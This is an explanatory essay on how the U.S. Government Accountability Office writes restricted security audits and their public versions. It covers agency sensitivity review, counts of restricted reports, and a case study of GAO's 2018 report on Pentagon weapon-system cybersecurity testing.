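# Public Versions of Restricted GAO Security Audits, and Whether GAO Could Audit AI Labs

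## What is GAO, and why does it write some reports the public cannot read?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is the audit agency of the United States Congress. Its staff examine how federal agencies spend money and run their programs, and report their findings to Congress. GAO publishes most of its reports on its website, but withholds a minority because they contain military secrets or details such as the weak points of a tax agency's computers. For many of these, GAO publishes a second report on the same audit that leaves out the protected material. This lets GAO closely examine systems whose details must be protected and still tell the public something about what it found. The companies that build the most capable AI models also run such systems, so the practice is relevant to how Congress might check their security.

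### An auditor that advises

Congress created GAO in 1921 and put it in the legislative branch, so its auditors do not work for the president whose agencies they audit. For fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), it had an appropriation of $811.9 million and the equivalent of 3,353 full-time staff. GAO's acting head, Orice Williams Brown, gave these figures to a Senate subcommittee in April (Brown, 2026, *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*). GAO's budget has been flat since fiscal 2024 while its costs have risen, and Brown expected staff to fall to 3,210 in fiscal 2027 even if Congress granted the 5.9 percent budget increase she requested.

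The permanent head of GAO, the Comptroller General, serves a 15-year term. By law, a bipartisan panel recommends at least three candidates to the president (Krawzak, 2026, *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down*). The president then nominates someone, and the Senate confirms. Brown has filled the post since December 30, 2025, when she succeeded Gene Dodaro (*Orice Williams Brown*, a speaker's biography from the accountants' association AICPA). President Trump's disputed choice, Eric Ueland, had cleared a committee by December 1, 2026 but still needed a vote of the full Senate (Heckman, 2026, *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee as Senate tees up year-end confirmation vote*).

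GAO relies mostly on two statutes for its authority. The Budget and Accounting Act of 1921 covers everything to do with how the government receives, pays out and uses public money. It also says that agencies must give GAO the information the Comptroller General requires about their duties, powers, activities, organization and finances. The Legislative Reorganization Act of 1970 adds the results of any program or activity that the government carries out under existing law. GAO describes this authority in its *Congressional Protocols*, the rules for accepting and delivering work that it drew up in consultation with Congress.

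GAO's authority is limited to federal funds and federal programs. When it receives a request, GAO considers whether the body in question receives federal funds or works under an existing federal law, and it can decline work outside its scope. For example, it does not audit purely state programs, but it does review Medicaid, which the states run partly on federal money.

GAO makes recommendations but cannot order anyone to change anything. It made 1,833 new recommendations in fiscal 2025, according to its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*. Agencies and Congress typically carry out more than 70 percent of GAO's recommendations, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan*. Brown said that by August 2025 agencies had carried out about 84 percent of the more than 4,000 cybersecurity recommendations GAO had made since 2010. The cybersecurity rate looks somewhat better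 by comparison because it gives agencies up to fifteen years, while GAO now measures its general rate over five. Both percentages also count small fixes and hard ones equally. If an agency refuses a recommendation, Congress can write it into law. Brown counted more than 30 provisions in the fiscal 2026 spending bills that were based on GAO's findings and recommendations.

### How an audit starts

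An audit can begin in three ways. Congress can mandate it in a law, a resolution, or a committee or conference report. A committee with jurisdiction over the program being audited can request it. Or the Comptroller General can start it on the office's own authority.

Audits of the last sort are rare. Brown told the senators that mandates and requests from Congress take up 95 percent or more of GAO's resources, and mandates alone make up about half of the work in progress. GAO reserves a limited share of its resources for subjects the Comptroller General picks, mainly emerging issues that may affect the country's future and questions of broad interest to Congress.

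GAO typically receives more than 600 new requests and mandates a year, GAO (2025) wrote on its blog, and it cannot start them all at once. The protocols therefore set an order:

1. mandates
2. requests from the senior leaders of either chamber, and from the chair or ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of a committee or subcommittee with jurisdiction
3. requests from individual members

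The current edition, GAO (2017), replaced versions from 2000, 2002 and 2004. GAO's *Reports*, its current web page for Congress, describes the order of priority a little more loosely and puts work required by statute and work for the leaders together at the front. Both descriptions put requests from a single member last. The 1970 Act gives such requests no standing of their own, but GAO does accept them.

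GAO gives requests from the minority, including those from ranking members, the same weight as requests from the majority, so a party that controls neither chamber can still commission an audit. If requesters withdraw their support, GAO still finishes the report if it has already spent significant resources on it or if the work is in the public interest. It then treats the report as though the Comptroller General had begun it, and publishes it like any other. Congress picks the subject, but GAO decides how to do the work and what it concludes.

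Near the end of an audit, GAO sends a draft to the audited agency, which may have up to 30 days to comment. If the draft contains national security or other sensitive information, the agency also checks it for material that must not be made public. This sensitivity review determines whether the public can read the report.

### What makes a report restricted

Information is classified when the executive branch has formally judged that releasing it would harm national security. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) covers a wider range of material that is not classified but that a law, regulation or government policy still protects from release. When a GAO report contains either kind, GAO treats it as a restricted report, does not publish it, and adds a suffix to its number.

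The suffix C stands for classified. GAO-19-154C, issued in January 2019, is about covert tests at the Transportation Security Administration, which screens airline passengers. In these tests, investigators pose as passengers to see what they can get past the screeners. Going by the report's title, the agency had improved its testing but still needed to base more of the tests on risk and fix weak points. The suffix SU stands for CUI. GAO-23-105654SU, issued in September 2023, is about how the Department of Defense tests the cybersecurity of weapons during development. The first two digits of each report number are the fiscal year. According to GovInfo, the government's document site, an R before the suffix, as in RSU or RC, marks a report in the form of correspondence.

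The need for secrecy is clear in some of these cases. *GAO opens up about secret reports*, by the R Street Institute, a think tank that welcomed more openness from GAO, gives the example of an audit of information security at the Library of Congress. Posting the audit online soon after GAO finished it could have undermined efforts to secure the network. But CUI covers much more than security. The SU reports from fiscal 2023 include one on the cost assumptions behind the Postal Service's new delivery vehicles and another on how long the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission takes to handle the intake of discrimination charges.

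The executive branch agencies that GAO audits, not GAO itself, decide which information is classified or CUI, and GAO has no authority to release what they have protected. A citizen cannot force GAO to release it under the Freedom of Information Act, the law under which people request federal records, because GAO is not subject to that law. The Federation of American Scientists (2015) reported that GAO will usually consider requests anyway. However, GAO cannot give out another agency's protected material.

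A public version is a separate GAO report on the same audit that leaves out the classified information and CUI. Sometimes GAO instead puts only the secret part in an annex. For example, GAO-16-846C is the classified annex to GAO-16-613, a report on the Navy's Arleigh Burke destroyers. A report number ending in C or SU can therefore refer to a whole audit or to a few technical details from an otherwise open one.

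GAO's protocols also use "restricted" for a temporary hold on publication that is unrelated to secrecy. A member of Congress who requested a report may hold back its publication for up to 30 days, perhaps to save the findings for a hearing. The protection on a C or SU report has no such time limit. Reports that answer a mandate cannot be held back in this way, because GAO's policy is to make them available to Congress and the public immediately.

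### The list of titles

Until October 2015 GAO did not publicize the existence of its restricted reports, and even people in Congress who were entitled to read them could miss them. That month GAO added a link to a list of titles at the bottom of its homepage, without announcing it. The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit with a long-running blog on government secrecy, noticed the link and reported it.

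The pressure had come from Congress. A congressional staffer told the Federation of American Scientists that some members and staff had complained that they did not know such reports existed, because GAO had neither indexed nor archived them. Not everyone in Congress wanted the titles published, and settling the matter took about a year. GAO's spokesman, Chuck Young, similarly told Government Executive (*GAO Gets More Transparent By Publishing List of Restricted Reports*, 2015) and Roll Call (*GAO Releases List of Restricted Reports*, 2015) that members were not always aware of reports requested by committees they did not sit on. He added that inspectors general, the watchdogs inside the agencies, typically publish the titles of their own restricted work, and that GAO wanted to do the same.

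So the list was mainly a way for Congress to find these reports, though the public also benefited. It does not make the reports public. Members of Congress and their staff can call GAO to get one. Anyone else must apply, and the application form, as quoted by Roll Call, limits classified reports to people with a security clearance and an official need to know.

A title can still reveal a lot, because GAO often states its main finding there, as in *Columbia Class Submarine: Construction Schedule Is Not Reliable* (GAO-23-105683SU). Other titles reveal less. In September 2015, GAO issued three reports on the security of state-run health insurance marketplaces, all with the same title except for a 1, 2 or 3 in place of the state's name.

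The list has gaps, some of them deliberate:

- It begins with reports issued after September 30, 2014. GovernmentAttic.org, a nonprofit that collects government records, had obtained and published GAO's restricted titles from 1971 to 2011, but that leaves more than two years that neither list covers.
- It omits any title that is itself classified.
- It omits reports that deal primarily with a single intelligence agency. Timothy Minelli of GAO's congressional relations office told the Federation of American Scientists that inspectors general in the intelligence agencies generally do not post such titles either, and put the number at probably less than a handful a year.

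Minelli's estimate suggests the intelligence exclusion leaves out few reports. The Federation's account gives no comparable figure for classified titles, so the list can only provide a minimum count.

### How many there are

The table shows the number of entries by fiscal year. The last two rows are based on a copy of GAO's *Restricted Reports* saved in July 2024, and the other rows on a copy saved in February 2023.

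| Fiscal year | Classified (C) | CUI (SU) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 14 | 29 | 43 |
| 2016 | 16 | 26 | 42 |
| 2017 | 14 | 30 | 44 |
| 2018 | 14 | 24 | 38 |
| 2019 | 17 | 23 | 40 |
| 2020 | 7 | 17 | 24 |
| 2021 | 4 | 28 | 32 |
| 2022 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 2023 | 8 | 21 | 29 |
| 2024 (to July 19) | 6 | 11 | 17 |

That makes 317 reports over the nine complete years. More than two thirds of them are SU, so most of what GAO withholds is not classified.

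The total fell from about 41 reports a year in the first five years to between 24 and 32 a year afterwards, and the number of classified reports fell the most. The pandemic is one plausible reason, since auditors cannot take classified papers home. GAO issued only two of the classified reports on the list between mid-March and the end of September 2020. But the classified count was still only eight in fiscal 2023, so the pandemic is unlikely to be the only reason.

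The table counts documents rather than audits. GAO issued a report on the Pentagon's information operations in August 2019 (GAO-19-510C) and another with the same title that October (GAO-20-51SU), which appear in different rows. Small jobs also count as much as large ones. Six of the 43 entries for fiscal 2015 are information security reviews that GAO issued on November 20, 2014, including one on the James Madison Memorial Fellowship Foundation.

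Restricted reports are a small share of GAO's output. GAO issued 671 products of all kinds in fiscal 2025. If it issued about as many in fiscal 2023, that year's 29 restricted reports were about 4 percent of the total. The 44 from fiscal 2017 would be under 7 percent of a similar total. Many restricted reports also have a public version, as GAO notes at the top of its list, so the share hidden entirely is smaller. It is hard to say how much smaller, because each entry gives only a title, number and date, and a reader has to search GAO's website for each public version. In 2015, the R Street Institute hoped GAO would next publish exactly how many of its restricted reports remained hidden, and why. The July 2024 copy of the list still has no such figure.

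## Who decides what is taken out, and how?

Audited agencies decide what in a GAO report is classified or CUI. GAO controls only its findings, its recommendations, and the wording of the public version after the protected material is removed. In its Agency Protocols, the rules it follows with the bodies it audits, GAO (2019) writes that it "does not determine the classification or sensitivity level of its products". For government information in general, the executive branch for the most part determines what is classified or controlled, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026).

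An agency has some control over how much criticism of itself the public can read. How much control it has depends on the steps between draft and publication, and on who can object during them.

### From the first meeting to the restricted report

GAO and the agency start planning for secrecy at the entrance conference, the first meeting of an audit, where they discuss precautions such as security clearances for the auditors. An agency normally can't keep the auditors out just because its records are secret. GAO has the right to see classified files, internal memos, unfinished drafts and confidential business data without first signing a nondisclosure agreement. One exception is in the statute on GAO's access, the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records*, which bars the Comptroller General from suing for records of activities that the president designates as foreign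 intelligence or counterintelligence. In most audits, though, secrecy limits what GAO can publish much more than what it can read.

Once the auditors have gathered and analyzed their evidence, they check the facts with the agency at an exit conference. They may bring a written statement of facts so that officials can confirm the key information is current, correct and complete. They can discuss preliminary conclusions and possible recommendations but do not hand these over in writing. Both sides should also agree on who at the agency will lead the sensitivity review, whom to contact at GAO, and how long the review should take.

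GAO then sends the agency the draft for comments and, where needed, a sensitivity review. The agency generally has 7 to 30 days for both. Until the agency finishes its review, GAO protects the entire draft at the level of the most sensitive information that went into it. If GAO is worried about a leak, it can require officials to read the draft in front of GAO staff and return every copy.

GAO handles the agency's comments very differently from its markings. The agency can dispute a finding but cannot veto it. If it disagrees, it must explain why, and GAO typically prints the agency's letter in an appendix, along with its own response. Under the Yellow Book, GAO's *Government Auditing Standards*, auditors should change the report if the agency's objections are valid and the evidence supports them, and otherwise explain why they disagree. If the comments do not arrive in time, GAO can issue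 the report without them.

The agency returns a copy of the draft marked to show which passages are protected and at what level, with any instructions for handling them. GAO also expects a single agency position on the markings, but GAO's protocols do not require the agency to give reasons for them. If several agencies review the draft and disagree on how highly to classify something, GAO tries to help them reach agreement. If that fails, GAO uses the level set by the agency the information came from.

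GAO offers the requester a copy of the draft when the agency gets its own, and later tells the requester when the sensitivity review is complete. Committee staff with the right clearances could compare the draft with the public version to see what was removed. If the Comptroller General started the audit, GAO offers the draft to its two oversight committees, one in each chamber.

GAO then issues the restricted report with the protected material still in it. Readers of a CUI report must have legal authorization to receive it, a need to know, or both, but they do not need the security clearance that a classified report requires. The agency's markings do not give GAO a reason to keep the report from Congress, because the statute on GAO's access states that it does not authorize withholding information from Congress.

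### Writing the public version

GAO does not have to issue a public version of every restricted report. Under the Yellow Book, auditors should make their reports public unless a law, a regulation or the terms of the audit limit who can have them. When they need to restrict a report, they may also issue a public version, and the guidance suggests considering the level of public interest in the program.

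For example, in September 2025, GAO issued a restricted report on how the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) protects veterans' health information. The audit included a computer system that supports research on the genes and health records of about 1 million veterans. To prepare a public version, GAO removed the sensitive information and sent VA the new draft for a second sensitivity review. It also asked VA officials to affirm that publication would not jeopardize the security of VA's systems. GAO published the public version, *Privacy and Cybersecurity* (2026), in May 2026.

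A second review makes sense because a rewritten passage can still reveal a secret, especially when combined with public information. But the review also gives the agency another chance to ask for cuts.

GAO used some of the eight months between the two reports to check on VA's repairs. The restricted report had made 13 recommendations for fixing weaknesses in the research system. By March 2026, VA had carried out nine of them and part of three others, so it had fixed most of the problems before the public read about them. The delay was safer for the veterans whose data is in the system, but it also meant that people without access to the restricted report couldn't press VA to act while the weaknesses were still open.

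### The disclosure paragraph

A public version normally has a short passage explaining that something is missing. In the VA report, the key phrases are:

- GAO "designated" the September report as "limited official use only". This wording suggests that GAO itself applied the label, which sits a little awkwardly with its statement that it does not determine sensitivity levels. It does not mention whether VA asked for the label.
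- GAO withheld the earlier report "because of the sensitive information it contained". This gives the reason in very general terms. The reader cannot tell whether GAO left out system names, technical settings or descriptions of particular flaws.
- The public version "publishes the findings discussed in our September 2025 report". This is a strong claim, because it implies that GAO removed details but kept the findings. Only someone with both reports can check it.
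- VA officials reviewed the draft to "affirm that the report can be made available to the public". So GAO sought the judgment of the audited agency before releasing the text.

According to the same passage, the September report covered whether VA's privacy policies met federal guidance, whether VA oversaw the privacy of data it shared with outside organizations, and whether it protected the data in the research system. The public version lists all three questions and adds a fourth, whether VA had fixed the weaknesses. GAO does not state in this passage that it used the same methods for the original questions in both reports. A sentence saying so would help readers know that the two reports rest on the same audit work and differ only in what they print.

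GAO has a lot of freedom in how it discloses omissions. Under GAO's *Reporting Confidential or Sensitive Information*, a page that reproduces the relevant part of the Yellow Book, auditors should disclose that they have omitted information and the circumstances that made the omission necessary. They can do so in general terms, without naming the official who made the decision, describing the kind of information, or saying how much they removed. If the omitted information was not needed to meet the audit's objectives, they do not have to mention the omission at all, so a report with no disclosure paragraph could still have something missing.

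### The rule against misleading omissions

Under a more demanding Yellow Book rule, auditors should consider whether an omission could distort the results or conceal improper or illegal practices. If necessary, they should revise the report so that readers do not draw the wrong conclusions.

Suppose auditors find ten weaknesses in a system and the agency marks the eight worst as CUI. A public version that described only the other two could be accurate and still badly mislead readers. The auditors would have to add something, perhaps a statement that they found other, more serious problems. But that statement would also go through the sensitivity review. If the agency insisted that even the number or severity of the weaknesses was protected, GAO could say little to correct the misleading impression. How well the rule works therefore depends on how willing the agency is to let GAO describe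 the problem in general terms.

The Yellow Book also lets auditors leave out information on their own judgment. Its example is detailed computer security information that someone could misuse if it appeared in a public report. The auditors can instead put such details in a report that goes only to those responsible for acting on the recommendations. This may be why GAO wrote that it had itself "designated" the VA report. GAO can therefore withhold more than the agency asks, but it cannot publish what the agency has marked.

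These rules are in the *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024), which applies to performance audits that began on or after December 15, 2025. The VA audit began in January 2024, so it would have come under the previous edition unless GAO adopted the new edition early. This probably makes little difference here, because the major changes GAO lists concern how audit organizations manage the quality of their work, and some new guidance on financial audits.

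### Who can delay publication

Only the original requester, not members who join the request later, can delay publication by asking for a 30-day hold. GAO extends the hold only in limited cases, such as when a related hearing is postponed. During the hold, the requester can share the report with other members of Congress. GAO can end the hold early, after telling the requester, if the report's contents leak or if either chamber is considering related legislation.

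The hold adds little delay compared with the time it can take to produce a public version. The VA report came out the day GAO issued it, so the requester, Representative Mark Takano, does not seem to have used a hold, and the eight-month wait came before that day. GAO's protocols set no deadline for following a restricted report with a public one.

An agency could probably delay the public version longer than a requester could. The agency's sensitivity review is due at the same time as its comments. If the comments are late, the protocols let GAO issue the report to Congress without them. They include no similar provision for publishing without a sensitivity review, and GAO protects the entire draft until the agency finishes that review. Congress would still have access to the draft during the delay.

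### Why GAO cannot publish anyway

GAO could not settle a dispute by publishing the disputed passage, even if its auditors thought VA's marking was absurd. By law, the Comptroller General must give a record the same level of confidentiality that is required of the head of the agency it came from. GAO's staff also face the same statutory penalties for unauthorized disclosure as the agency's staff.

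This duty is part of what GAO accepts in exchange for such wide access. Agencies would have more reason to resist its requests if their secrets lost protection when shared with GAO. But this arrangement serves Congress much better than the public, because Congress can read the full report.

GAO is not subject to the Freedom of Information Act, but its own rules, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Public Availability of Government Accountability Office Records* (2003), commit it to following the spirit of the Act. GAO's Chief Quality Officer must acknowledge or grant a written request for records within 20 days. If the officer refuses, GAO must identify what it is withholding and explain why. The requester then has 60 days to appeal to the Comptroller General, and the rules provide no appeal outside GAO.

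The exemptions are broad, and let GAO withhold records such as classified material, trade secrets and draft reports. GAO can also withhold records of work it did for a congressional requester, unless the requester authorizes their release. Since most of GAO's work comes from Congress, this exemption could cover a large share of its files.

GAO's policy is also not to release another organization's records to people who may not be entitled to get them from that organization. It refers requesters to that organization. Someone who wants the evidence behind a restricted report could therefore have to ask the audited agency. GAO keeps more control over its own notes of interviews with officials. It asks the agency whether any part should stay private, but GAO's Chief Quality Officer decides.

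Inspectors general inside federal agencies work under different rules from GAO. In December 2025, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General published only a web page about its *Evaluation of a Classified program FY 24-1* (2025). The office stated there that the report was classified and that no redacted version was available, but it directed readers to file a request under the Freedom of Information Act. Such a request might well fail, but readers have a legal right to make it, which GAO does not offer.

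### The agency marks the evidence against itself

There are good reasons to let agencies make these decisions. The people who run a weapon or a computer network usually know best what an adversary could do with a particular detail. An auditor might not realize that a seemingly harmless number gives a clue to how a system works. Agencies might also be more guarded with GAO if it could overrule their markings.

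The agency that marks passages for removal also has an interest in how the report makes it look. A fact can be both dangerous and embarrassing, such as a security flaw that officials have known about for years. The agency can mark too much even when everyone acts in good faith, because an official who lets a secret through may face serious consequences, while one who marks a harmless paragraph will probably face none.

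The markings also affect GAO's public database of recommendations that agencies have not yet carried out. It omits those that the agency deems classified or sensitive, so an agency can keep both a weakness and its failure to fix it out of the database. GAO can still report on progress in general terms, as it did with VA's 13 recommendations.

If GAO disagrees with a marking, it can ask the agency to reconsider. It can also word the passage more generally, as it did in 2018 when it described weaknesses in Pentagon weapons without naming the weapons. And it can make sure the requester understands what the public version leaves out. When testimony for a public hearing draws on restricted work, GAO also asks the agency to review the statement first, on a faster schedule.

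Formal challenges to classification are possible, but they may be of limited use to GAO. GAO's *National Security* (2021) describes the process at the Departments of Defense and State. An authorized holder of information who has reason to believe that it is improperly classified can challenge the classification in writing. If officials reject the challenge, the holder can appeal to senior officials at the same agency. GAO's examples of authorized holders are executive branch and contractor staff with the relevant clearances. GAO's auditors are neither, although the examples may not be exhaustive. The report also covers informal challenges, which seem better suited to an auditor already in regular contact with the agency.

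Even a good process for challenging classification would leave out most restricted reports, which contain CUI instead.

### Objections to excessive marking

Disputes over how a particular GAO report is marked can easily stay out of public view. GAO publishes an agency's objections to GAO's findings, but its protocols do not call for publishing GAO's own objections to the agency's markings. GAO and Congress have, however, questioned how agencies mark information in general.

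In 2006, GAO found that the agencies it reviewed used 56 different labels for sensitive but unclassified information, 16 of them at a single agency, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Most of the labels had no governmentwide rules on when to use them or how to apply them consistently, and each agency set its own policies. Without a common standard, an auditor would often have found it hard to argue that an agency had misused a label.

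The government has since introduced Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) as a common framework for such material. This addresses part of GAO's complaint because agencies now share categories, but it does not change who applies them to a GAO draft.

GAO's 2021 report to Senator Chris Murphy describes how someone can contest a classification at the Departments of Defense and State. This is useful for oversight, but the report does not show that either department hid an audit finding. Similarly, the 2006 review found that the system made inconsistent marking likely, but did not show that any agency had used a label to avoid embarrassment.

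GAO's protocols explain how an agency reviews a new draft, but they do not set a date for reviewing an old restricted report again. In 2015, the R Street Institute noted that GAO had put a formerly restricted 2011 report on tax whistleblowers online, while a 1979 report on the Pentagon's laser-guided weapons was still missing from GAO's website after 36 years. The think tank found this odd and wanted GAO to say publicly when it would release the reports that remained hidden. The 1979 report may still have contained real secrets, or nobody may have gone back to check.

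## What did the 2018 report on Pentagon weapons reveal and withhold?

When an agency marks a passage as restricted, GAO can sometimes publish a more general version of it, and in October 2018 it published a whole report written that way. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (GAO-19-128) describes how Department of Defense testers broke into weapons under development, often with basic tools, but it does not name any of the weapons.

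The 2018 report was the first in a series of reviews requested by the Senate Armed Services Committee on how the Defense Department protects the weapons it develops from cyberattack. At the time, the department planned to spend about $1.66 trillion on its portfolio of major weapons, including aircraft, ships, satellites and radios. Software in these weapons can control functions ranging from missile targeting to a pilot's oxygen supply, so an intruder could cause physical harm.

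### Two common misreadings

The military's own test organizations hacked the weapons, and GAO's auditors read their reports afterwards. The trade publication FCW wrongly ran the headline "GAO hacks DOD weapons systems", which a research blog repeated (beSpacific's *DOD Just Beginning to Grapple with Scale of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*). The tests were part of the department's normal process for developing weapons, and the earliest took place in 2012, five years before the audit began. A news summary, Newser's *Audit*, wrongly attributed them to the Senate committee's request.

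GAO's publicity made the mistake easy to make. At the top of its web page for the report, GAO mentions "testers playing the role of adversary" but doesn't say who employed them, though the fuller summary below is clearer. Raj Chitikila (2019), the GAO assistant director on the audit, later identified them as DOD's in *DOD Weapon System Cybersecurity*, in a slide headed "DOD Testers Easily Took Control".

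The evidence is more credible because the department had little reason to exaggerate how easily its own testers broke into its weapons. But GAO could only learn about attacks that the testers had tried and written down.

GAO wrote GAO-19-128 in unclassified form, so it is also a misreading to treat it as a censored copy of a secret report. GAO told the committee it would give Congress a classified briefing on the findings. GAO's lists of restricted titles from December 2018 and February 2023 include no written companion to the report. The next report number, GAO-19-129C, belongs to a classified report issued eight days later, but it covers communications for nuclear forces. The lists omit classified titles, so a companion could exist, but GAO mentioned only the briefing.

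A briefing is harder to trace than a restricted report. An aide who joins the committee two years later can ask GAO for a C report by its number, but would have to know that a briefing took place before asking about it.

### What GAO examined

The audit ran from July 2017 to October 2018. GAO drew on two main sources of evidence about the weapons, and selected them separately:

- **Test reports.** The auditors read cybersecurity assessments of selected weapons that the department had tested between 2012 and 2017. They chose at least one program from each military service and a mix of weapon types.
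- **Interviews with program offices.** They spoke to officials at nine offices that manage major weapons programs. GAO picked these to cover every service and to include weapons with many connections to other systems. It called the sample non-generalizable, meaning that nobody should project from these nine offices to the rest.

GAO also interviewed the military's test organizations, the National Security Agency (NSA) and outside experts, such as those at the research organizations RAND and MITRE. It did not look closely at contractors' facilities, contracts or microelectronics.

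The tests took place late in development, so programs still had a chance to fix the flaws before troops received the weapons. The results were also somewhat dated by 2018. Because weapons take many years to develop, GAO expected the tests to reflect mostly policies from before about 2014, when the department began to take the problem more seriously.

GAO made no recommendations, so the department did not have to formally accept or reject anything, and the report added nothing to GAO's public database of open recommendations. Anyone who wanted to know whether the department had dealt with the findings would have to wait for another audit.

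### What the testers managed to do

In one test, two testers needed an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to take full control of it. In another, the team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several weapon programs had installed commercial or open-source software without changing the default passwords, so the testers looked them up online.

A department test official told GAO that such times are a poor measure of security, because a determined adversary could spend months or years breaking in and would hardly care whether a password took hours or days. GAO printed this objection in a footnote but kept the nine-second example to show how easily the team got in, not to measure the weapon's overall security.

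Once inside a system, testers could often do a lot. One team watched the operators' screens in real time and could manipulate the system. Another made a message pop up telling users to insert two quarters to continue. A third downloaded 100 gigabytes of data. In some cases, scanning a system, which takes little skill, shut down parts of it, and one team had to stop its test for safety reasons. Some programs did better. One weapon satisfactorily kept out remote attackers, but not insiders or people with physical access, who could include a visitor touring a ship.

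The operators often failed to notice the test teams. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately "noisy". When a team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators did not suspect one because unexplained crashes were normal. Another weapon's intrusion alarm correctly detected the testers, but the operators ignored it because it was always red. In one test the operators spotted the testers and tried to block them, but the team easily got around the block.

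The programs already knew about some of these flaws. An earlier assessment of one weapon had found 20 vulnerabilities, and the program had corrected only one by the next test. The testers used the same flaws to take control again. Program officials said they had identified a solution but that, for some reason, nobody had put it in place, and they blamed contractor error. In another test, the team exploited 10 flaws known to the program. The one-in-20 figure comes from a single test report, so it isn't a repair rate for the whole department.

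### Why GAO expected more flaws

GAO concluded that the department probably knew about only a fraction of the flaws in its weapons. Most assessments lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system it tested. With so little time, testers look for the easiest way in and don't try to find them all. They also tended to imitate attackers of low to moderate skill.

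The department had not tested some weapons at all, and the tests it did run had limits. One weapon used its contractor's corporate network, which the test team was not allowed to attack. In another case, security concerns kept the team from attacking through classified networks. The tests GAO reviewed did not cover counterfeit parts, and they generally left out industrial control systems, such as those that run a ship's engines.

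This is a good argument that more flaws existed, but it gives little idea of how many. GAO drew a diagram of the gap between known and actual flaws but did not estimate its size. The argument also means that later progress is harder to measure, because better testing will find more flaws even if the weapons are getting safer.

Many program officials told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a cybersecurity assessment. Officials at one defense agency listed the security controls they had installed but could not point to test results. The test reports, however, contained examples of controls that did not work as intended. One weapon restricted what each user could do but sent its internal communications unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and log in with it.

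Officials whose systems had been tested sometimes called the tests unrealistic because the testers received more information and access than an adversary would have. The test organizations and NSA replied that adversaries have fewer limits on time and money than testers do, and that the extra help lets a short test imitate a more capable attacker.

The testers' reply is convincing for attacks by a foreign government, which could spend years studying a weapon. It is less convincing for the most striking numbers, because GAO did not state how much help the two-person team had. If the team had design documents, an outsider starting from nothing might need far longer than an hour. A default password or unencrypted communications would still be weaknesses however the testers found them.

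### What GAO left out, and how

GAO was fairly open about what it withheld: details of the vulnerabilities, the names of the nine program offices, and which test reports it had read. This was more specific than the disclosure in the Department of Veterans Affairs audit, which referred only to "sensitive information". The need for secrecy is plausible, since the Department of Defense typically classifies vulnerabilities in weapons already in use as Top Secret or higher.

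To write around the secrets, GAO used several devices:

- It drew a fictitious weapon to show how much software a real one contains and where an attacker could get in.
- It was, in its own words, "deliberately vague", and cut details that might identify a weapon.
- It used famous public attacks as illustrations. Next to the section on poor detection, for example, it described the theft of millions of federal personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management, where the intruders had at least 14 months inside the network.
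- It quoted unclassified sentences from classified documents, including a 2014 study by the National Research Council, which described the Navy as at the "crawl" stage of a "crawl-walk-run" journey.

The department then did a security review and cleared the report for publication. GAO did not say whether the department asked for any cuts.

These devices work well for explaining how an attack happens, but they make it hard to judge how serious each break-in was. The weapon that two people took over in a day could have been a missile or a radio. Readers also can't tell how many weapons the examples came from, because several could describe the same one.

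Secrecy also caused problems inside the department. Officials who assessed weapons' vulnerabilities could not tell other programs about the specific flaws they found. Experts told GAO that designers could therefore unknowingly repeat mistakes that had already caused trouble elsewhere. Some operators, including people responsible for defending the systems, lacked the clearances to read about threats to those systems. GAO's vague public report may have been the broadest account available to some of these people.

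### "Nearly all" of how many?

GAO stated its main finding in several ways. The most careful version is that nearly all major programs the department operationally tested between 2012 and 2017 had mission-critical vulnerabilities. Elsewhere GAO wrote of "nearly all weapon systems that were under development", without limiting the claim to those tested, and the section's heading refers to "most" weapon systems under development.

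GAO did not say in any version how many programs were tested, how many had such flaws, or how many test reports its auditors read. Readers cannot infer these numbers from the nine program offices, because GAO chose those offices for interviews.

The missing number matters because "nearly all" could mean nine programs out of 10 or 57 out of 60. If the tested weapons were a random sample of a much larger group, the lower end of the usual 95 percent confidence interval would be about 56 percent of all weapons for the first result and about 86 percent for the second.

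The tested weapons were not a random sample. Some weapons had not been tested because they were too early in development, others because they entered service before the department emphasized cybersecurity testing, and others because officials worried that a test would disrupt operations. Before about 2014, program offices also tried to avoid cybersecurity assessments, arguing that their weapons had no cybersecurity requirements. GAO cautioned that untested systems were not necessarily more or less secure than tested ones.

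So the careful version is more reliable. The Pentagon testing director's annual report for 2017 gives it some support, as it also found that tests consistently turned up mission-critical vulnerabilities. A reader can reasonably conclude that the problem went well beyond one badly run program and that simple attacks often worked. The GAO report does not support a percentage for all American weapons or any conclusion about a particular weapon.

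The two missing totals probably would not have helped an attacker. Reporting that testers had found critical flaws in, say, 38 of 40 programs would not identify any of them, unless the group was so small that people could guess its members. GAO gave no specific reason for leaving the totals out.

### The response in 2018

The department sent GAO technical comments on the draft but no letter disputing the findings. GAO incorporated the comments where it thought appropriate. After publication, a department spokesperson, Major Audricia Harris, told CNN that "we are continuously strengthening our defensive posture" and mentioned network hardening and work with allies and industry (ExecutiveGov's *Maj. Audricia Harris*). Her quoted statement does not address the test results.

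Some press coverage was careful. On the day of release, Axios' *Report finds cyber vulnerabilities in U.S. military weapons systems* (2018) noted that the department had not tested every system and that the known flaws were probably a small sample. The next day the committee's chairman, Senator James Inhofe, said the report had highlighted a "shocking reality", in a statement quoted by Federal Budget IQ, a budget news service.

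Congress passed the main law on the subject in 2015, three years before the report. Section 1647 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2016 required the Secretary of Defense to evaluate the cyber vulnerabilities of every weapon system by the end of 2019 and to develop ways of reducing the risks. The department had also issued or updated at least 15 policies and guidance documents since 2014. The report drew attention to work that had already begun, and it came out a little over a year before the section 1647 deadline.

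### What has improved since, and what has not

GAO returned to the subject in March 2021 with *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, which found that the department had better access to experts, more guidance and more testing. The programs GAO selected for review had carried out or planned more cybersecurity tests during development than past programs had.

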